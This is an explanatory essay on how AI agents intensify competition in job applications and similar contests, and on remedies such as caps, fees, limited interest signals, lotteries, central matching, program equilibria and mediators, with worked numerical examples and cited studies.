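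The people in these tournaments hardly changed their strategies when language models joined. But Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, found that people chose lower numbers against language models than against other people in a game where players try to guess a fraction of the average guess. More of them also chose zero, the equilibrium. The players explained their choices by the models' reasoning ability and, unexpectedly, by their willingness to cooperate. An agent's reputation for cooperation could therefore be worth something to its principal if rivals respond to what they believe about the agent, as they did in this game. She gains nothing by choosing an aim to impress rivals if they respond as little as people did in the election game.

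## Ways to stop the race: caps, prices, limited signals, lotteries and agreements

Ana can't end the race by holding back on her own, because Ben would get the job more often. Somebody has to change the rules for both of them, or they have to make an agreement that neither can break. A remedy is useful only if it removes a loss that contestants suffer, such as wasted effort, crowding or lost information, and people can't easily get round it. Most remedies also disadvantage somebody, often the contestant who was ahead.

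### Caps

In the contest for a job worth 100, Ana and Ben each use an agent that costs 5 and halves the cost of effort to 0.5 per unit. Each makes 50 units of effort and ends up with 20 on average, compared with 25 before they had agents. If the employer caps effort at 10 units, each spends 5 on effort and 5 on the agent, still has an even chance of getting the job, and ends up with 40 on average.

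The cap also weakens the reason to buy an agent. Ten units of effort would cost 10 by hand, the same as the agent's fee plus the cheaper effort. Under a stricter cap, an agent would save less than its fee and could not put Ana ahead of Ben, so neither of them would want one.

Ana still has an incentive to cheat. If Ben obeys the cap and she doesn't, her best choice is about 35 units of effort, which gets her the job 78% of the time.

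| | Ben obeys the cap | Ben breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana obeys the cap** | 40, 40 | 12.4, 55.3 |
| **Ana breaks it** | 55.3, 12.4 | 20, 20 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, and only enforcement gets Ana and Ben out of it. Cheating while the rival obeys gains 15.3, so an employer who catches one cheat in four needs a penalty of more than 61 to deter it. Effort is also hard to see. An employer can reject a two-page letter, but she can't tell whether an agent wrote 100 one-page drafts and sent the best.

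A cap on effort favours whoever finds effort harder. Suppose that neither Ana nor Ben has an agent, and that each unit of effort costs Ana 1 and Ben 2. A cap of 10 units lowers Ana's expected payoff from 44.4 to 40 and raises Ben's from 11.1 to 30. If Ana finds effort easier because she is better at the job, the employer loses too, because both candidates now make the same effort and it no longer shows who is better.

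Loose caps can increase spending, as Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale showed in "Caps on Political Lobbying" (1998) for contests that the highest effort always wins. Suppose Ana and Ben compete for a prize worth 100, and each unit of effort costs Ana 0.5 and Ben 1. Without a cap, Ben makes no effort half the time, and they spend 50 between them on average. With a cap of 45 units, Ana can no longer outdo Ben if he goes to the limit, so both go to the limit every time and together spend 67.5.

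A limit on the number of applications is easier to check, and it directly reduces congestion. In the example with 1,000 applicants and 100 jobs, a cap of five applications each would let employers read everything they received and give applicants a reason to choose jobs that suited them. Similarly, applicants to British universities can choose at most five courses through UCAS, the central admissions service, while the Common App in America allows 20 colleges. The UCAS limit is hard to evade because nearly all British applications go through the service.

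An employer acting alone can limit only the applications it receives. In the forum post *Openai Residency 2026 Inquiry on Application*, someone who had applied for five research jobs at OpenAI says they had to wait 180 days before applying again, so they couldn't apply for a residency they hadn't known about. They could still send hundreds of applications elsewhere. A cap may hurt applicants like this one, though a single post can't show whether it improved OpenAI's hiring. The US National Institutes of Health's limit of six proposals a year stops any researcher from sending 40, but it probably can't reduce the total by much, because few had been sending more than six.

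Better evidence comes from an experiment in an online labour market, described in John Horton and Shoshana Vasserman's "Job-Seekers Send Too Many Applications" (2021). Randomly chosen job advertisements had a limit on applications, which the employer could lift by clicking a button. Those jobs attracted 11% fewer applicants, with no detectable effect on the chance of a hire or the quality of the match. This suggests that mild caps can reduce applications without harming hiring, but the experiment took place before chatbots could write the applications.

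Any per-person cap requires a way to tell people apart. Shahidi and colleagues point out that someone banned from a platform can open another account. One answer they discuss is *proof of personhood*, which confirms that each account belongs to a different person. The World Foundation does this by scanning people's irises. Such a system needs very wide adoption to be useful, and it would shut out applicants who don't want their eyes scanned to use a job site.

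### Prices

A fee discourages extra applications without forbidding them. Suppose an hour of Ana's time is worth $20. An application took her an hour by hand, which cost her $20. With an agent it takes six minutes, which costs her $2, so she went from five applications to 50. An $18 fee per application brings the cost back to $20, and she sends five again. Instead of $100 worth of time, she now gives up $10 worth of time and $90 in fees, which someone else receives.

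Whether applicants gain depends on who that is. In the contest for one job, suppose Ana and Ben pay a tax of 2 on each unit of effort, so that with their agents a unit costs 2.5 altogether. Each stops at 10 units, spending 5 on effort and 20 on tax. After paying for the agent they keep 20 each, exactly as they did without the tax. If the government gives each of them 20 back, in a way that doesn't depend on what they personally paid, they keep 40, as they did with the cap. (They would do slightly better still by giving up their agents, which at this tax rate don't save enough to justify the fee.)

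The economist Robert Frank has long argued for taxing positional spending. In *Luxury Fever* (1999) he proposes a steeply progressive tax on each household's spending, measured as income minus savings. He argues that if all rich families bought smaller houses, their houses would still rank in the same order, and the money saved could pay for something more useful. But such a tax also falls on spending that has nothing to do with rank. A tax on AI agents would have the same problem, because it would discourage people from using them to find a suitable job as well as to polish a cover letter.

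Upwork already charges freelancers for proposals. They pay with tokens called Connects, and can bid extra for a place at the top of the client's list. The basic charge discourages careless proposals, but the extra bids create a new contest for rank, and the platform keeps the money. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that social networks might charge for each post. They also describe how Cloudflare, a company that manages website traffic, lets site owners charge AI agents for reading their pages. This fee covers a cost that each visit imposes on the owner, which is the usual economic reason for taxing a harmful activity.

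The strongest objection to fees is that they select partly for wealth, because $18 matters far more to an applicant who has been out of work for a year than to one with savings. Even very small charges can have this effect. In 1997 the ACT, an American admissions test, began letting candidates send their scores to four colleges for free instead of three, which saved them $6. Amanda Pallais (2015) found that candidates then applied more widely, and that those from low-income families went to more selective colleges. Fee waivers for poor applicants help, but somebody has to check their incomes.

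Requiring applicants to spend time instead of money partly avoids this objection. Royle (2026), in *CEO of the top-rated hiring platform says the job market is so bad*, reports that Greenhouse has bought a maker of AI voice interviewers so that employers can interview every applicant. Daniel Chait, Greenhouse's chief executive, expects this to remove the incentive to apply in bulk, because nobody wants to sit through thousands of interviews. But nobody receives the time applicants spend, as they would a fee. If 500 people each do a 20-minute interview for one job, they use up 167 hours between them. And if agents learn to take the interviews, only applicants who do their own will spend the time.

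### Limited signals

Another option is to let Ana apply for as many jobs as she likes but mark only one or two as the jobs she most wants. Because her marks are limited, they show employers which jobs she prefers, even if her agent writes a warm letter to every employer. The marks still help when everyone uses them. If 1,000 applicants each mark one of 100 jobs, each job gets ten marked applications on average, and employers can start with these applications from people who particularly want to work for them.

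Since 2006, the American Economic Association has let new economics PhDs signal interest to two employers. Peter Coles and colleagues (2010) estimated that a signal raised the chance of an interview by about seven percentage points. But the candidates chose where to send their signals, and some may have picked employers who would have interviewed them anyway.

Soohyung Lee and Muriel Niederle came closer to measuring cause and effect in "Propose with a Rose?" (2015), the experiment on a Korean dating site. Most members could attach a virtual rose to two of their proposals, but some, chosen at random, had eight. A rose raised the chance of acceptance by about 20%. Many members didn't use all their free roses, so part of the benefit went to those who understood the system.

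The effect of signals depends on how many each applicant can send. In 2022, American residency programmes in orthopaedic surgery began to let each applicant send 30 signals. With that many available, not signalling a programme suggests a lack of interest, so the signals work more like a cap on applications.

In June 2025 Greenhouse launched Dream Job, which lets job seekers mark one application a month as their first choice. Fortune (2025) compared it to the roses and "super likes" on dating apps. Greenhouse (2025) reported just over 10,000 marked applications at the launch, and by July 2026 the total was nearly half a million. Chait told Royle that candidates who use the mark are hired at roughly five times the rate of other candidates.

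This doesn't show that the mark makes anyone five times as likely to get a job. Suppose that 1,000 ordinary applications lead to five hires, as they do at Greenhouse's American customers, but that 800 come from unsuitable candidates who apply for every job. The other 200 then succeed 2.5% of the time, five times the overall rate of 0.5%. If people mark only applications for jobs that suit them, those applications will also succeed 2.5% of the time, even if no recruiter looks at the mark.

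Recruiters do look at the mark. From Day One's *Reimagining the Candidate Experience as a Strategic Advantage* says they can filter applicants by it, and Greenhouse's *Smarter, faster, more human* recommends using it to decide whom to contact first. So the mark may cause some of the fivefold difference. But part of that effect could come from moving marked applications ahead of equally good ones, which helps one applicant at another's expense. Jon Stross, Greenhouse's president, told From Day One that a mark shows genuine interest but doesn't mean the person is qualified. A fair test would hide the mark from recruiters in a random half of cases, then compare who got hired and how long they stayed.

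An applicant could mark two first choices by opening two accounts, or by using two platforms if Greenhouse's competitors introduced marks of their own. If about a fifth of advertised jobs are ghost jobs, as Greenhouse estimates, and applicants spread their marks evenly across advertised jobs, about a fifth of marks are wasted on jobs that nobody is trying to fill. An applicant who urgently needs any job also can't honestly claim a special interest in one.

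### Lotteries

A lottery removes the reason to compete. If the employer drew lots between Ana and Ben, neither would need an agent or even a letter, and each could expect 50. Under most proposals, the judge first rejects entries that fall below a minimum standard, then draws lots among the rest. Contestants still have to reach the standard, but they gain nothing by exceeding it.

A lottery hurts the best contestants and the judge who would have picked them. If the employer could have told from Ana's letter that she is the better candidate, drawing lots means hiring Ben half the time. If agents have made the letters useless, the employer is already choosing at random and loses nothing by drawing lots. A lottery therefore becomes easier to justify as signals get weaker, as long as the judge can still tell who meets the standard.

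Using contest theory, Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom (2019) found that when a funder can support only a few proposals, the effort scientists waste on writing them may be worth about as much as the research itself, and that a partial lottery would reduce this waste. New Zealand's Health Research Council draws lots among eligible proposals for one of its grants. But when Mengyao Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed applicants, most said the lottery had not changed the time they spent on their proposals, although 63% found it acceptable. Perhaps they kept spending as much time because they weren't sure how good a proposal had to be to qualify.

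Cheap entry also tempts people to enter more than once. In 2023 employers submitted about 759,000 eligible registrations to the lottery for American H-1B work visas, and more than half were for people with several registrations. The government then began drawing people instead of registrations, and the total fell to about 470,000 the next year.

### Batches instead of queues

Stock exchanges could remove most of the reason to be fastest by processing orders in batches instead of one at a time. Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then carry out all the trades at a single price. Being 10 microseconds faster than a rival would help only if news broke in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, which would happen about one time in 10,000.

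Suppose a share is on offer at £10.00 when news makes it worth £10.05. At present, the first program to respond gets it for £10.00. In a batch auction, several programs' orders would arrive together and the highest bid would win. Competition would push the price up to about £10.05, so the slow seller would lose almost nothing.

If an exchange replaced continuous trading with periodic auctions, traders with the fastest equipment would lose their advantage and might move to exchanges that hadn't switched. Exchanges may not want to switch either. Eric Budish, Robin Lee and John Shim (2024) argue that they profit from selling fast connections and data to the racers. Some European exchanges run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading, but their experience doesn't show what would happen if everyone had to use the auctions.

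If an employer reads applications in order of arrival and stops after 50, an agent that applies the moment a job appears has an advantage. The employer can remove that advantage by setting a deadline and reading 50 applications at random, although if 500 arrive, 450 still go unread.

### Central matching

A central match also handles the applications. In *deferred acceptance*, the best-known method, each applicant ranks the jobs and each employer ranks the applicants. A computer then sends each person's application to their first choice. Each employer provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest and rejects the others. Rejected applicants go on to their next choice, where they may displace someone. When no rejected applicant has anywhere left to apply, the matches become final. Applicants gain nothing by being quick or by misstating their preferences, and no employer makes an offer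 to someone who has already taken another job.

Few labour markets use central matching, partly because people would have to rank so many options. Shahidi and colleagues think agents could make it practical by turning a person's description of what she wants into a complete ranking. An agent could also notice preferences she hasn't mentioned. For example, if a home buyer keeps choosing houses near parks, the agent could ask whether green space matters to her.

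*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested agents based on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in markets with five applicants and five places. In some runs the agents negotiated freely for up to 30 rounds, while in others the applicants' agents submitted rankings to one of five matching methods. The study ran each combination of model, type of market, preferences and method 100 times.

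Deferred acceptance produced a stable matching at least 86% of the time in every combination. When the agents negotiated with randomly assigned partners, the best combination reached 60%. Negotiation worked better when applicants' agents could choose whom to approach. In a few cases it almost always succeeded, but results varied widely. The agents also reported their preferences truthfully more often than people had in earlier experiments.

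| Method | Truthful agents | Truthful people |
|---|---|---|
| **Deferred acceptance** | 95% | about 55% |
| **An adjusted version that sometimes rewards a lie** | 87% | about 70% |
| **Applicants choose in random order** | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The last row is only a rough comparison, because the people received different instructions. Another method makes every acceptance final immediately, so an applicant who ranks a popular employer first and is rejected may find her second choice already filled. Agents often misreported their preferences under this method, and those that did often got better places. A rule that people fail to exploit may therefore stop working when agents replace them.

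Each agent in the experiment knew exactly what its principal and everyone else wanted. Real agents would have to find out, and their mistakes would end up in the rankings. Deferred acceptance also removes the crowding but not the contest for rank. Employers still have to compare applicants, so Ana gains from a more persuasive letter. When applicants choose in random order, she gains nothing from it because employers' opinions play no part. However, employers may get people they would never have hired.

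### Agreements between agents

Ana and Ben might not need anyone else's rules if their agents could make a binding agreement. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described one way to do this in "Program Equilibrium" (2004). Each player submits a program that can read the other program's code before it acts. Ana's program could make 5 units of effort if Ben's is identical to it, and 25 otherwise. If Ben submits the same program, both make 5 units, and at a cost of 1 per unit each of them keeps 45. If he submits anything else, Ana's program makes 25 units, and he can keep at most 25. So neither has a reason to submit a different program.

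Agents from different companies would not have identical code, and a difference of even one space would end the cooperation. Later versions don't require identical code. In one by Caspar Oesterheld (2019), a program cooperates unconditionally in a small share of cases. In the rest, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response.

Ana still has to know that the code she sees is the code that will run, and that Ben won't also send a letter he wrote himself. Seeing a language model's code would not tell her much, because the model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can fully interpret, and on a prompt that Ben can change. With 500 applicants, the agreement would have to cover all of them, or anyone who held back would be at a disadvantage.

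Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2022) offer a more modest idea in "Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing". Even if principals disagree about who should win and can't predict how their agents will play, they can still agree to give both agents new instructions. The change is a *safe Pareto improvement* if each principal is sure to do at least as well as under the old instructions, however the agents would have played.

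For example, Ana and Ben could have their agents bid worthless tokens instead of making real effort. The agents treat spending a token as if it were making a unit of effort. A computer draws the winner, with each agent's chance proportional to the tokens it bids, and the loser withdraws. If both agents would have made 25 units of effort, Ana and Ben each expect 50 instead of 25. If Ana's agent overvalues the job by 20%, she gets the job 54.5% of the time either way, but with tokens she expects 54.5 instead of 24.8, and Ben expects 45.5 instead of 20.7. Both gain without having to agree on what their chances should be.

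This works only if the agents spend tokens as they would have spent real effort. Once Ana knows that tokens are worthless, she will want her agent to spend a million of them. Somebody therefore has to check that each agent has the same instructions it would have had without the agreement, which is harder than checking its code.

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, propose *mediators*, outside parties that influence which agents people deploy. A mediator could ban a tool, charge for it, recommend a choice to each party or decide what information to release. In one of their examples, two parties use agents to negotiate a contract. Each chooses a cheap or an expensive model, and the second can also give its agent a tool for looking up market prices, which helps it claim a larger share.

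| | First party | Second party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No mediator: cheap models, with the tool** | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| **Mediator bans the tool: cheap models** | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |
| **Expensive models, without the tool** | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |

The ban produces the highest total but leaves the second party slightly worse off, so that party would object unless the first paid it at least 0.05, which the first could easily afford. Both parties would also do better than they do without a mediator if they chose expensive models and didn't use the tool. Banning only the tool can't achieve this, because each party would then switch to the cheap model.

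Sometimes a mediator can change what people do just by promising a payment, without ever having to make it. In another example, two parties want their agents to use the same format for messages but prefer different ones. The mediator promises to compensate the first party if it uses its favourite format and the second doesn't. The first party then has no reason to give way, so the second uses that format too and the mediator never pays. A mediator could instead toss a coin and recommend the same format to both, which is fairer. Such recommendations work because each party wants to follow them if the other does. They could also send applicants to different employers when too many would otherwise pick the same one. But Ana won't follow a recommendation to go without an agent if she does better with one whatever Ben does. The mediator would have to change her payoffs or remove the option of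 using an agent. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that there is often no central authority that could impose this on people who use open-source agents.

### Agreements at someone else's expense

A binding agreement can also help contestants exploit the people they compete for. Suppose Ana and Ben are again selling taps for $60, and each submits a pricing program that keeps the price there as long as the other's program is identical. This prevents a price war that would have brought the price down to $50. The same kind of program saved them effort in the contest for the job, where the extra effort benefited nobody, but here it stops customers from saving $10 on each tap.

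The token contest could also harm the employer, who sees only the application of whoever wins the draw. She loses nothing if the letters would have been uninformative. But if Ana is the better candidate and her letter would have shown it, the employer may hire Ben without knowing that Ana was interested. The employer is better off if she sets the rules herself, or at least knows about the agreement and can refuse it.

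Competition law already covers some agreements between rivals to compete less. In 2019 the US Department of Justice challenged the National Association for College Admission Counseling over rules that restricted colleges from recruiting students who had already committed elsewhere. The rules saved colleges some effort but may have kept students from getting better offers, and the association dropped the rules. Central matching has also been challenged. In 2002 a group of young doctors sued over the American residency match, claiming that it helped hospitals hold down residents' pay. Congress protected the match from such claims in 2004, and the case never went to trial.
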